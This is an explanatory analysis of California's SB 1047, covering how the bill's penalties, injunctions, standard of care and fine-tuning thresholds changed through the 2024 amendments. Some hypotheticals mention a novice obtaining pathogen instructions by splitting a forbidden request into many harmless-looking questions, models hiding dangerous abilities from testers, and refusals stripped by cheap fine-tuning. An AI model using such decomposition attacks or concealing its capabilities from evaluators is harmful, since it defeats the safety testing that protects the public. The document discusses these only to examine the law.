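| Text | Civil penalty for a developer | Injunctions | Start dates in the clause |
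|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February to 8 April | Any violation | Only after harm or with an imminent risk, except shutdown orders | None |
| 5 and 20 June | Any violation | Same | Damages from 1 July 2025; penalties and deletion from 1 January 2026 |
| 3 July | Any violation | Only after harm or with an imminent risk, including shutdown orders | Penalties from 1 January 2026 |
| Final text | Only violations that cause harm or constitute an imminent risk | No harm condition | The same penalties from 1 January 2026 |

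The start dates gave developers time to prepare. A California law passed in 2024 normally takes effect on 1 January 2025, so for a year the duties would have applied without the large penalties. The June texts also delayed damages by six months and deletion orders by a year, and during that year they barred shutdown orders unless the model presented an imminent threat. The July text kept only the delay for penalties, so if a model had hurt someone in early 2025, a court could have issued an order or awarded damages straight away.

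### What the August amendments changed

The August amendments removed the harm condition from injunctions and applied it to penalties instead. Calvin presented the limit on penalties as a response to "stakeholder concerns about premature enforcement". Anthropic was among those who had asked for limits on enforcement before any harm occurred.

The condition also changed when it moved. In July, the *model* had to have caused harm or pose an imminent risk. In the final text, linked on FastDemocracy, the *violation* had to cause the harm or constitute the risk. To sue over harm, the state would have had to show that the company's violation caused it, not just that the company had broken a rule and its model had hurt someone.

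The condition still covered more than disasters, because it kept the low threshold of harm to property and also included "theft or misappropriation of property". If a developer neglected its security duties and thieves copied the model's weights, the violation would seem to have caused a theft of property, so the state could have sought a penalty even if the thieves never used the model.

The bill also kept penalties for a violation that constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". It did not define "imminent", so much would have depended on how a court interpreted the word. If a public model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, but nobody was known to have tried, the Attorney General could argue that the risk was imminent because anyone might start that day. The developer could answer that a danger without a known attacker is only a possibility. A narrow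 reading would have limited penalties mostly to injuries that had already happened.

The final text listed "injunctive or declaratory relief" (declaratory relief is a ruling on what the law requires) but set no condition for granting an injunction, so the ordinary California rules would have applied. Calvin described these as allowing injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he called "high but reachable when truly necessary". California courts can be more willing to grant an injunction when a statute expressly lets a public official ask for one, so the bar may have been somewhat lower than he suggested. An Attorney General would still have found it easier to get an injunction against the release of an untested model than one over a missing signature.

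The final text no longer named deletion or shutdown as remedies, but the Attorney General could still ask for "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". A judge could therefore have ordered deletion or shutdown in an extreme case. The Attorney General could also have asked for an order enforcing a developer's own protocol if the developer kept a model running after the protocol's conditions for a shutdown had been met.

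Damages remained available too, including punitive damages, which under California's Civil Code require proof of oppression, fraud or malice. The early texts specified damages "to persons aggrieved", but the July and final texts dropped those words, leaving it unclear how money won by the Attorney General would reach victims. The Attorney General could also recover the legal costs of a successful suit.

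Some penalties had no harm condition even in the final text. A developer that punished a whistleblower could owe the penalty in California's Labor Code, which was far smaller than the penalty based on computing costs. Auditors and operators of computing clusters had their own, lower limits. Earlier texts had applied the 10 and 30 percent limits to anyone who broke the bill's rules. Under the July text, a cloud company that failed to check the customer behind a $200 million training run could have owed up to $20 million. The final text limited the penalty for a first violation to $50,000.

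The state could penalise a cloud company for failing to record a customer's email address even if no one was hurt, but it could not penalise a developer merely for having no safety protocol.

### Three cases under the July and August texts

In each case below, the developer used $200 million worth of computing power, and the violation was its first and happened after 1 January 2026.

#### No protocol and no harm

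A company trains and releases a model without ever writing a safety and security protocol. The model proves harmless.

Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to $20 million. A court could not have ordered the company to write the protocol, because the model had caused no harm and posed no imminent risk. The July text also allowed "any other relief", but a judge probably would not have used that phrase to get around an express limit in the same clause. If the company kept refusing to write a protocol, the state could have sued again for up to $60 million.

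Under the final text, the company would have faced no penalty, but the state could have asked a court to order it to write and publish the protocol. The state would have argued that an untested model of this size threatened irreparable injury, and the company would have pointed to months of harmless use. If the state won, the company would have had to do what the law had required from the start and pay the state's legal costs. It would therefore have had little reason to comply before receiving a letter from the Attorney General.

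#### A dangerous release caught in time

A developer could release a model with weak safeguards even though its own tests show that the model can help a novice produce a pathogen. An employee could tell the Attorney General a week later, before anyone has misused the model.

Under the July text, the state could have sought a penalty of up to $20 million without proving that the model posed an imminent risk, but it would have needed that proof to get the model off the market. The final text required the proof for the penalty but not for an injunction, so the state could have asked a court to suspend access at once and argued about imminence later. This is probably better for the public, since stopping the release is more urgent than punishing it.

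The difference would have been greater if the employee had reported the plan a week before the release. A model on the company's own servers might not have posed an imminent risk, so a court applying the July text could have refused to intervene. Under the final text, the Attorney General could have sought an order requiring the developer to finish its safeguards before releasing the model.

Neither text offered much help if the company had published the weights, since no court order could have recalled the downloaded copies.

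#### A release followed by deaths

A company skips a test that would have revealed a dangerous ability. Someone uses the model in an attack that kills 40 people.

Both texts allowed a penalty of up to $20 million, an injunction and damages. If a court awarded $5 million for each of 40 deaths, the damages would come to $200 million before any punitive award, ten times the maximum penalty. The August amendments therefore changed little in the kind of case the bill was written for, provided the state could prove that skipping the test had contributed to the deaths.

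That proof would have been the main difference. If the company had run every test and its only offence was sending a yearly filing two months late, the July text would have allowed a penalty, but the final text would not, because the delay had caused no deaths. Real cases would often have been less clear, with a company that had neglected several duties and experts who disagreed about whether any of those failures had made the attack possible.

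### The arguments over penalties before harm

The objection to early penalties is that the state may punish the wrong thing. Before an accident, nobody can be sure which precautions matter, and several of the bill's duties depended on words such as "reasonable" and "unreasonable". The Attorney General could have sued a careful company for choosing one kind of test over another, and the company might have spent its money on pleasing the state's lawyers rather than on safety. After an accident, a court can use evidence to determine what went wrong and whether a reasonable developer would have prevented it.

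Defenders of early penalties can point out that the law often punishes conduct before it causes harm, as when police ticket speeding drivers who have hit no one. A speed limit is more precise than "unreasonable risk", but many of SB 1047's duties were nearly as clear as a speed limit, such as having a written protocol and reporting a theft within 72 hours. The worry about vague standards is no reason to exempt violations of these clear duties.

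The other argument for early penalties concerns harms larger than a company can pay for. Suppose skipping a test saves a developer $5 million and adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost $10 billion. The expected harm is $10 million, so the test is worth running. But if the company has only $2 billion, that is the most it can lose:

- expected loss from liability: $2 billion × 1/1,000 = $2 million;
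- saving from skipping the test: $5 million.

Without a penalty, a company that cared only about money would skip the test. If skipping it carried a $20 million penalty and the state had a one in four chance of finding out, the expected penalty would be $5 million. That would raise the expected cost of skipping the test from $2 million to $7 million, making it cheaper to run the test. A penalty that applied only after the disaster would not help, because the company would already have lost everything it had.

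This reasoning is weaker for the richest developers, which could pay for a larger share of the damage and so have more to lose. It also leaves out reputation and executives' desire not to cause a massacre. But liability after a disaster can be hard to establish, even against a rich company, because the state or the victims must prove that the model contributed, and a terrorist who used several tools may leave little evidence of which one mattered.

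Injunctions could have made up for some of the lost deterrence. If the developer in this example earned $5 million a day from its model, an order suspending the model for two weeks while it ran the missing test would cost it $70 million in revenue, more than three times the maximum first penalty. The threat would have been credible where a judge could see a serious danger, but much less so where a company had no protocol and its model had caused no harm so far. The final text allowed no large penalty in that second case either.

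## From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The Attorney General could win a case under SB 1047 only if a court found that the developer had broken one of its duties. Several of those duties set a standard for how confident or careful a developer had to be, and that standard changed twice. In February 2024, a developer could clear its model only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The 5 June amendments replaced that phrase with "reasonable assurance", which lowered the confidence a developer needed in its model. The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which shifted the focus to the developer's conduct, although the ban on releasing a dangerous model still did not mention care.

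### The wording from February to August

The February text, which went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, contained both earlier standards. The stricter one required a developer to reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability. It applied to the positive safety determination, a finding that exempted a developer from most duties, and to the tests in the safety and security protocol. The protocol as a whole only had to provide "reasonable assurance" that a developer who followed it would either produce no hazardous model or prevent critical harms from one.

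The word "possibility" set a demanding standard, because almost anything is possible. "Reasonably" softened it, but the bill did not specify by how much. The digest in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that the April amendments renamed the determination but kept this wording.

The 5 June text on FastDemocracy used "reasonable assurance" in all these places and added a definition, under which the term "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". If experts still saw a 3 percent chance that a model had a hazardous capability after thorough testing, a strict reader of the February text would have denied the exemption because a possibility remained. Under the June text, 97 percent confidence could well have been enough. But the definition did not set a minimum, so a developer could not tell whether 80 percent would also be enough.

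The same amendments required the protocol's safeguards to prevent only an "unreasonable risk" of critical harms, whereas previously the safeguards had to be sufficient to prevent the harms themselves. On 20 June, the privacy committee applied this limit to the rest of the protocol. A developer then needed reasonable assurance that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harms, which is easier to give than assurance that the model is harmless.

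The California Chamber of Commerce complained that, under the 5 June wording, developers still could not tell before training whether they could give the reasonable assurance needed for an exemption (quoted in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024).

The table compares the main clauses.

| Clause | 7 February | 5 June | 20 June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempting a model | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "Reasonable assurance" that it has none | No exemption | No exemption |
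| Aim of the protocol | "Reasonable assurance" of no hazardous capability, or of safeguards that prevent critical harms | Same, but safeguards only had to prevent unreasonable risk | "Reasonable assurance" of producing no model with an unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model |
| Tests in the protocol | Sufficient to "reasonably exclude the possibility" | Sufficient for "reasonable assurance" | Same, about unreasonable risk | A procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" the risk |
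| Safeguards before release | "Reasonable safeguards" | Same | Same | "Reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" |
| Release despite an unreasonable risk | Developer must "refrain" | Same | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The August change affected the protocol and its tests most. It changed little for safeguards before release, which already needed only to be reasonable. Still, a developer that carefully chose a safeguard that later proved inadequate would have had a slightly better defence under the final text.

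The final bill required the protocol to specify measures that would satisfy "the developer's duty to take reasonable care" to avoid producing a dangerous model, but no other clause created that duty in those terms. The closest clause required developers to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks. A court would probably have found the duty in one of these two clauses.

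### Where "reasonable assurance" comes from

The phrase "reasonable assurance" is best known from financial auditing, where an auditor gives reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. American auditing standards describe this as a high but not absolute level of assurance, because auditors check only some of the records and a skilled fraudster can forge those. SB 1047's definition also said that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty, but it did not say that the assurance had to be high.

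Lawyers also know the phrase from other areas of regulation. Under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, public companies must keep accounting controls that provide "reasonable assurances" of proper bookkeeping. Congress later defined reasonable assurances as the degree of assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in their own affairs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can issue an operating licence for a nuclear plant only if it finds reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering the public.

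In those settings, either the parties have detailed standards or an expert agency makes the decision. SB 1047 had neither. A developer would have given assurance about its own model before training it, and a court might have had to decide years later whether that assurance was good enough. Lawyers would have had no earlier cases on how much confidence in an AI model was reasonable, and no settled technical standards to rely on. Andreessen Horowitz complained in its August letter that the field lacked standardised metrics and benchmarks for assessing AI safety.

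Calvin, whose organisation sponsored the bill, gave two reasons for the August change: developers cannot foresee every harm because models can behave in unexpected ways, and reasonable care is already the most common standard in tort law, the law of compensation for injuries.

### Confidence and conduct

A court applying "reasonable assurance" would have asked how strongly the evidence supported the claim that a model was safe enough. "Reasonable care" would have changed the question to whether the developer had acted as a reasonable person would in its position. Neither standard made a developer automatically responsible for a bad outcome.

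The two questions often have the same answer, because careful testing is how a developer becomes confident. The answers differ when the best available tests are poor. Suppose nobody can reliably tell whether a developer's planned model will hide dangerous abilities from testers. The developer plans to use every known test and hire outside experts to look for problems. It has been careful, but its plan may still not provide reasonable assurance.

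Under the July text, such a developer might have been unable to write an adequate protocol, which it needed before it could lawfully train the model. The same protocol could have been adequate under the final text. This was probably the change's greatest benefit to developers.

Anthropic had raised this problem in July, objecting that the state could penalise a company whose tests did not provide "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe, even though the best practices for such tests were still "the subject of original scientific research". It described safety protocols as public records of what companies believed reasonable care to be, which would change as the real threats became clearer.

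But if nobody can be reasonably confident that a model is safe, that may be a good reason not to build it. A standard based on conduct is easiest to meet when the least is known about a model's safety, because a developer isn't careless for skipping a test that doesn't exist. The harms SB 1047 covered were large enough to make this a serious objection. The ban on dangerous releases partly addressed it, but since June the bill had contained no similar ban on training.

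Reasonable care can still be demanding. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the federal judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). On this approach, a person is negligent if they omit a precaution when

B < P × L.

Suppose a $1 million test would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $50 billion. The expected loss is $50 billion ÷ 10,000 = $5 million, so a reasonable developer would run the test. Juries do not have to use the formula, and nobody could have estimated such probabilities precisely for a new AI model. But reasonable care could require unusually expensive precautions against an unlikely disaster if the possible loss was large enough.

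The standard would also have risen over time. Once researchers had developed a good test for a danger, a developer that didn't use the test would have found it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

### The four factors

The final text on FastDemocracy listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. They developed from a provision in the February text about jury instructions, in which a judge explains the law to jurors.

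That provision required the Frontier Model Division to draft model instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a hazardous capability, and to consider five factors in doing so. The Division would submit the drafts to the Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts. By 5 June, the provision still listed the five factors, but the instructions were now for lawsuits over violations of the developer's duties, and the council could decide whether to adopt them.

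When the August amendments removed the Division, a shorter version of the list moved into the section on enforcement.

| Factors for the jury instructions, 7 February | Factors in the final text |
|---|---|
| Rigour and detail of the protocol the developer faithfully implemented; extent and quality of its safeguards, tests and other precautions | Quality of the protocol |
| Whether the developer followed the protocol, and whether doing so fully might have avoided the harm | How faithfully the developer implemented and followed the protocol |
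| Whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior in rigour and detail to those of comparable developers | The same comparison with developers of comparably powerful models, covering quality and implementation |
| How carefully the developer investigated, documented and measured the risks, as far as the state of the art allowed | Quality and rigour of its investigation, documentation, evaluation and management of risks of critical harm |

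Two of the February factors, on the protocol and its precautions, share the first row.

In July, Anthropic had asked for a clause making the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care. The bill already contained most of this language, but only as advice for drafting optional jury instructions. The final text made the factors part of the law, so a court had to treat a protocol's quality as relevant.

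The move also changed which cases the factors covered. In February they applied to lawsuits by injured people. In the final text they applied to whether a developer had taken reasonable care "as required in Section 22603", which set out its duties under the bill. A judge in an ordinary negligence case could have considered them but would not have had to.

The final list dropped the question of whether following the protocol might have prevented the harm. That question makes sense after an accident, but the Attorney General could now seek an injunction before one. The final list also included how a developer managed risks. A company that carefully documented a danger and then ignored it would have done well under most of the old fifth factor, but badly under the new fourth factor.

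The comparison with other developers could have raised standards. If three leading companies hired outside biologists to test their models and a fourth did not, the Attorney General could have used the difference as evidence against the fourth. The bill's requirement to publish redacted protocols would have made such differences easier to find. But the comparison would have been less useful if all the leading companies had the same weakness, or if one company's model was far more advanced than the others.

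For this reason it mattered that the factors were "relevant but not conclusive". Negligence law has long treated industry practice the same way. In 1932, Learned Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for not equipping them with working radios, even though radios were not yet standard in the industry. A developer likewise could not have escaped responsibility just by showing that its competitors were equally careless.

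The final text did not say how to weigh the factors against each other. Suppose one developer promises ten tests and runs nine, while another promises three and runs them all. The first has the better protocol but followed it less faithfully, and would also have broken a separate duty to implement its protocol as written. Companies therefore had some reason to promise less, although a weak protocol would have counted against them under the first and third factors.

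SC Magazine's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics* quotes one critic who asked who would evaluate "reasonable care" and whether a government board would do it. A court would have made the final decision. Before any lawsuit, the developer's auditor would have assessed "reasonable care" every year. Someone would also have had to judge "reasonable assurance", with less precedent to guide them.

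### The release ban had no such qualifier

After the August amendments, the ban on release still applied whenever there was "an unreasonable risk" of critical harm, with no mention of "reasonable care."

On a strict reading, a developer could have broken this rule despite taking every reasonable precaution. The Legislature put "reasonable care" in several neighbouring clauses but left it out of this one, and courts often treat such differences as deliberate. The four factors would not have helped the developer, since they applied only to deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

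The word "unreasonable" allows a more lenient reading. Lawyers commonly define negligence as conduct that creates an unreasonable risk of harm, so the ban may have included an idea of fault without mentioning care. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". This is close to circular, and it leaves out what the reasonable person is supposed to know. A careful developer would almost never break the ban if that person knows only what the developer could have discovered before release, but could break it by accident if the person also knows what researchers discovered afterwards.

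The choice between the two standards would have mattered most when the state sought a penalty for a past release. It would have mattered much less for an injunction, because a court can order a company to fix a danger without finding it at fault. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) gives the example of a court ordering a developer to reduce an unreasonable risk before it continues to distribute a model commercially. By that point the developer knows about the risk, and having been careful earlier doesn't justify leaving the public exposed to it.

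The ban also covered a gap in the testing clause. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, says the protocol's tests had to establish that the risk of critical harm was not unreasonable. The clause itself required only a procedure that took reasonable care to *evaluate* whether the risk was unreasonable. A developer could therefore have satisfied the clause with an excellent test that revealed a serious danger, but the ban would then have prohibited the release.

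If the developer had no safeguard that could reduce the danger, it had to keep the model off the market, however much care it had taken. In a 2025 analysis of a later AI bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed SB 1047's ban on dangerous models separately from its duty to implement reasonable safeguards.

### A danger that careful testing missed

Suppose a company follows a detailed protocol for testing its new model. It hires outside biologists, gives them fine-tuned copies, and finds no way for a novice to get dangerous help. In March 2026 it offers the model to the public through its own servers. In September, a researcher discovers that a novice can split a forbidden request into 40 harmless-looking questions and combine the answers into instructions for making a pathogen. Nobody has yet used the method to hurt anyone.

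#### Under the February standard

The company would probably have made a positive safety determination after its tests. Although the determination was wrong, it protected the company unless the missed risk was foreseeable, and the risk was foreseeable if a comparable developer had discovered it before release. The determination was therefore unreasonable if a rival had found the method in February, even if the rival kept it secret, and the company owed all the duties it thought it had avoided. The determination would probably have stood if nobody had found the method.

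#### Under "reasonable assurance"

After the 20 June amendments ended the exemption, the main question was whether the company's planned tests were enough to provide reasonable assurance. The company's sincerity and effort would not have settled this. The company could argue that the definition did not require practical certainty, so missing one method did not prove its tests inadequate. The state could reply that tests which never combined several answers could not justify much confidence about a model that answers millions of questions.

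#### Under "reasonable care"

Under the final text, the court would have asked whether a reasonable developer would have tested for this kind of misuse. Published research describing the method, or competitors' protocols that included such a test, would have been strong evidence against the company. A competitor's secret discovery would have been much weaker evidence, because the company could not have known about it.

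The likely results depend on what other people knew in March:

| Knowledge at the time of release | February text | July text | Final text, duties of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had found the method | Determination probably stands | Assurance possibly sufficient | Probably no breach |
| A rival had found it and kept it secret | Determination unreasonable | Assurance possibly sufficient | Probably no breach |
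| Published research described it | Determination probably unreasonable | Assurance probably insufficient | Probably a breach |

The August change would have helped the company most in the first two situations, where it had done everything a developer in its position could be expected to do. The change would have made little difference if the company had ignored published research.

The release ban might still have applied in all three situations. Once the company learned of the method in September, it would have had to block it or suspend access to the model if the risk was unreasonable. The court's reading of "unreasonable risk" would have determined whether the company had already broken the ban between March and September.

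### Did the bill only restate negligence law?

Supporters presented the new standard as familiar law. The *Section-By-Section Summary* points out that developers could already be liable for failing to take reasonable care, and says SB 1047 is clearer than existing tort law. Anthropic told Newsom that the bill clarified existing law so that developers "may share responsibility for foreseeable downstream risks".

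Before the August amendments, Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill went far beyond tort law. It cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo*, a 2022 California Supreme Court decision on how contracts can bar negligence claims for purely financial losses. The firm said developers' existing liability was limited because most software comes with a contract. It also objected to the bill's complex obligations and its penalties.

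The contract argument does not apply well to the worst harms SB 1047 covered. A person killed in a biological attack has usually signed no agreement with the AI company, and death is not a purely financial loss. The argument is stronger for cyberattacks, where much of the damage may be lost business. In 2019, the California Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a large gas leak could not recover lost income if they had suffered no injury or property damage. Under ordinary negligence law, an AI developer might therefore have owed nothing for a large part of a $500 million disruption. SB 1047 would have allowed the Attorney General to recover "monetary damages" but did not specify whether they included such losses.

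The bill also clarified when negligence law would require an AI developer to protect people from someone else's crime. California courts generally do not impose such a duty unless the defendant had a special relationship with the criminal or the victim, or helped to create the danger. A developer could also argue that a terrorist's decision to attack broke the causal link between its model and the deaths. SB 1047 expressly required developers to take reasonable care against harms that their models materially enabled, including many crimes by users. The state would still have had to prove that the developer was careless, but the developer could no longer have argued that it had no duty to guard against other people's misuse.

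Legal scholars disagreed about how much ordinary negligence law could do. In a 2024 RAND report, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that developers could already face considerable liability, especially if they released models without rigorous safety procedures. They also found substantial uncertainty about how courts would apply the law. Their findings support the view that the bill would have clarified a duty that probably already existed.

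Gabriel Weil, a law professor, was less confident in negligence. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argued that a developer could take the precautions a court would expect and still release a system that nobody knew how to make safe. Weil favoured strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. SB 1047 did not impose strict liability, but it addressed part of the problem by banning the release of some models that no available precaution could make acceptable.

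The bill also left ordinary negligence law in place. Its duties were "cumulative" with those under other laws, so a developer that complied with SB 1047 could still have lost a lawsuit brought by an injured person. If the developer had violated the bill, such a lawsuit might have been easier to win. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like the injured person and thereby caused the kind of injury the law was designed to prevent. This presumption would have added little if the violation was itself a failure to take reasonable care, since the injured person would have had to prove carelessness anyway. It could have helped much more if the developer had broken a specific rule, for example by never writing a protocol.

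The supporters' claim was therefore mostly right about the level of care. After August, the bill required roughly the care a court would already have expected from a reasonable developer. But it also required developers to write down their precautions, let an auditor examine them and answer to the state before anyone was hurt, which ordinary negligence law did not.

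## When fine-tuning made a company a developer

SB 1047 required reasonable care only of a "developer", so a company that altered someone else's model needed to know whether it counted as one. Under the February 2024 version, the main duties stayed with the original developer, however much another company fine-tuned the model. The June amendments transferred those duties to the company doing the fine-tuning if it used more than a set amount of computation, which was first 25 percent of the amount used in the original training and then 3 × 10^25 operations. The August amendments also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million before the duties transferred.

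Open-source developers disagreed about how much fine-tuning should make a company a developer, though people often spoke of them as one group. Companies that publish weights, such as Meta, wanted to stop being responsible for what others did to their models. Startups that download those weights wanted to keep fine-tuning them without taking on a developer's duties. A lower threshold helped the publishers and hurt the startups, and a higher one did the opposite.

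### February: every modified copy was a derivative

The February text defined a derivative model as a modified or unmodified copy of another model, or a combination of a model with other software. It excluded only "an entirely independently trained" model. The main duties fell on the original model's developer, which had to take reasonable steps to stop people from causing critical harm with derivatives and set "reasonable requirements" for the companies that made those derivatives. For a downloadable model, those requirements would presumably have been licence terms, which people intent on causing harm would ignore.

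Commentators who defended the bill stressed that it required little of fine-tuners. Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* said that if the bill covered Meta's planned Llama-3 400B, Meta would have all the duties, not the people who modified the model. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* said that outsiders could retrain or fine-tune a released model without further tests. The campaign for the bill made the same promise in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*.

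The February text made no exception for derivative models in three lesser duties: reporting safety incidents, re-evaluating safeguards and publishing prices. A company selling access to a fine-tuned model might have had these duties, unless it was "an application developer using sourced models", which the definition of a developer excluded. By 5 June, amendments had limited the reporting and re-evaluation duties to original models.

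Under the bill, a company could download a published model such as Meta's, train it further with twice the original computation, and leave Meta responsible for safeguards against misuse of the result. *Thoughts on SB 1047* criticized the bill for not reasonably defining when a company was making a derivative rather than training a new model.

The definition also created a loophole, because it included copies of *any* model. A company could take a small free model trained with 10^24 operations, train it further with 3 × 10^26, and argue that the result was a derivative because it was not entirely independently trained. If that argument succeeded, the company would have escaped the main duties, and the small model's developer had no duties either because the bill did not cover that model. The wording supported the argument, though a court might well have rejected it.

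### 5 June: 25 percent of the original computation

Under the California Legislature's 5 June text, a model stopped being a derivative if someone fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who explains that above this threshold, the altered model becomes the responsibility of whoever fine-tuned it, not the original developer. Below it, he says, the original developer "did most of the work" and still bears the consequences.

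This gave publishers the limit they had lacked. It also stopped companies from avoiding a developer's duties by fine-tuning a small free model, since 3 × 10^26 operations is 300 times 10^24.

But a fine-tuner could not apply the rule without knowing how much computation the original developer had used, which companies often keep secret. The amendments therefore required developers that gave others access to a model in a form they could fine-tune to provide enough information to work out the threshold. As Mowshowitz explained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the original developer had to reveal its total computation, and the fine-tuner could then divide it by four.

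The threshold also rose with the computation used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, it was 2.5 × 10^26. Someone could have fine-tuned that model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the amount needed for a new model to be eligible for coverage, and the original developer would still have been responsible for the fine-tuned version.

The duties for a model fine-tuned above the threshold were also unclear. Such a model was not a derivative, but the bill did not specify whether the original training counted towards the 10^26 operations and $100 million that made a model covered. If it did, the fine-tuner had the full duties. If only the fine-tuning counted, a company that spent $60 million on it fell short of $100 million, and nobody had the main duties for the new model. Mowshowitz assumed the first reading, which is more natural because the finished model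 contains the results of both rounds of training.

### 20 June: a fixed line

The 20 June amendments removed that doubt. A model created by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations became a covered model, and whoever did the fine-tuning was its developer. A model fine-tuned using fewer operations was a derivative. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the same threshold in its summary of the July text.

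With a fixed threshold, fine-tuners no longer needed the original developer's figures, and the committee deleted the duty to supply them. The change also helped publishers of very large models. The old threshold was 25 percent of the original training compute, so the new one, 3 × 10^25 operations, was lower for any model trained with more than 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The publisher of a 10^27 model would have been responsible for fine-tuning that used up to 3 percent of the original compute, down from 25 percent. Companies fine-tuning such models would have become developers after using much less compute.

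The Assembly privacy committee's staff still doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety up to this threshold. They noted that, according to leaked specifications, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They estimated that the 50 to 100 examples that can begin to change a model's behaviour contain roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth as many. If computation rises in proportion to tokens, that share of a $100 million training run would cost about $1.50.

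A change in behaviour is not necessarily dangerous, and the bill required reasonable safeguards rather than a guarantee. Still, the comparison shows that the compute threshold had little to do with risk. It was a measure of who had done a substantial share of the work, but a person could remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of 3 × 10^25 operations.

The staff's remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division change both the fine-tuning threshold and the main computing threshold starting in 2027. That would have alarmed startups, because if the Division had lowered the fine-tuning threshold to 10^23 operations, a company spending $100,000 on fine-tuning (at $100 million per 10^26 operations) would have needed a safety protocol and a yearly audit.

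### August: a $10 million minimum

The August amendments addressed this fear by adding a cost condition. Fine-tuning now made a company a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations *and* cost more than $10 million, based on average cloud prices when the fine-tuning began. The Government Operations Agency took over the power to change the operations threshold, but only the Legislature could change the dollar threshold, apart from inflation adjustments starting in 2026. Calvin called the dollar threshold "permanent" and said its purpose was to further protect the open-source ecosystem. A fine-tuner who stayed below it had no developer's duties under the bill, although ordinary negligence law and criminal law still applied.

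A second amendment concerned models fine-tuned by more than one company. For example, one company might fine-tune a published model with 2 × 10^25 operations and release the result, and another might then add 1.5 × 10^25. The total would exceed the threshold, but the second company might not know how much the first had used. Calvin explained that only a person's own fine-tuning would count, so neither company would be a developer.

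This could have encouraged companies to divide a large job between them. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to prevent deliberate evasion. The bill also defined a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so two companies that planned the work together could have counted as one person.

A company whose fine-tuning costs were near the limit still had to plan ahead, because the duty to write a protocol applied before training began. If it expected to spend $9 million but spent $11 million, it could have found that it should have written a protocol months earlier.

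### Two fine-tuned models under the four texts

Take an original model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations at a price of $25 million per 10^26. It cost 5 × $25 million = $125 million, enough to meet the $100 million floor for covered models. Two companies download and fine-tune it:

- The first uses 3.5 × 10^25 operations, or 7 percent of the original computation. Its cost is 0.35 × $25 million = $8.75 million.
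- The second uses 4.5 × 10^25 operations, or 9 percent. Its cost is 0.45 × $25 million = $11.25 million.

The table shows who would have had the main duties for each altered model. Its entries for the final text follow the rule that the bill's supporters described.

| Text | $8.75 million of fine-tuning | $11.25 million of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Original developer | Original developer |
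| 5 June | Original developer | Original developer |
| 20 June | Fine-tuner | Fine-tuner |
| Final text | Original developer | Fine-tuner |

Under the 5 June text, both companies were far below the threshold of 1.25 × 10^26 operations, which would have cost $31.25 million to reach. The fixed threshold that followed made both companies developers. Under the August amendments, the first company was no longer a developer, and the original developer was again responsible for its model.

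Anthropic's proposal included an alternative limit of 10 percent of the original model's cost, which would have been $12.5 million here, and the original developer would have been responsible for both models. The Legislature adopted only the $10 million minimum, so the companies most likely to become developers by fine-tuning were those working on the most expensive original models.

### When the dollar minimum would have mattered

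At 2024 prices, the new condition initially had no effect. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, so anyone who crossed the operations threshold had already spent three times the $10 million minimum. The minimum could matter only if computing became cheaper or the agency lowered the threshold.

| Price of 10^26 operations | Cost of 3 × 10^25 operations | Operations that $10 million buys | Condition that is harder to meet |
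|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $30 million | 1 × 10^25 | Operations |
| $33.3 million | $10 million | 3 × 10^25 | Neither |
| $25 million | $7.5 million | 4 × 10^25 | Cost |
| $10 million | $3 million | 1 × 10^26 | Cost |

The price of compute therefore had to fall by about two-thirds before the cost condition exempted anyone. Mowshowitz expected this to happen by January 2027, when the agency could start changing the compute threshold. In his thezvi guide to the August text, he concluded that the agency would in practice be able to raise the threshold but not lower it. If compute had still cost $100 million per 10^26 operations by then, the agency could have lowered the effective threshold from 3 × 10^25 to 10^25 operations, but no further.

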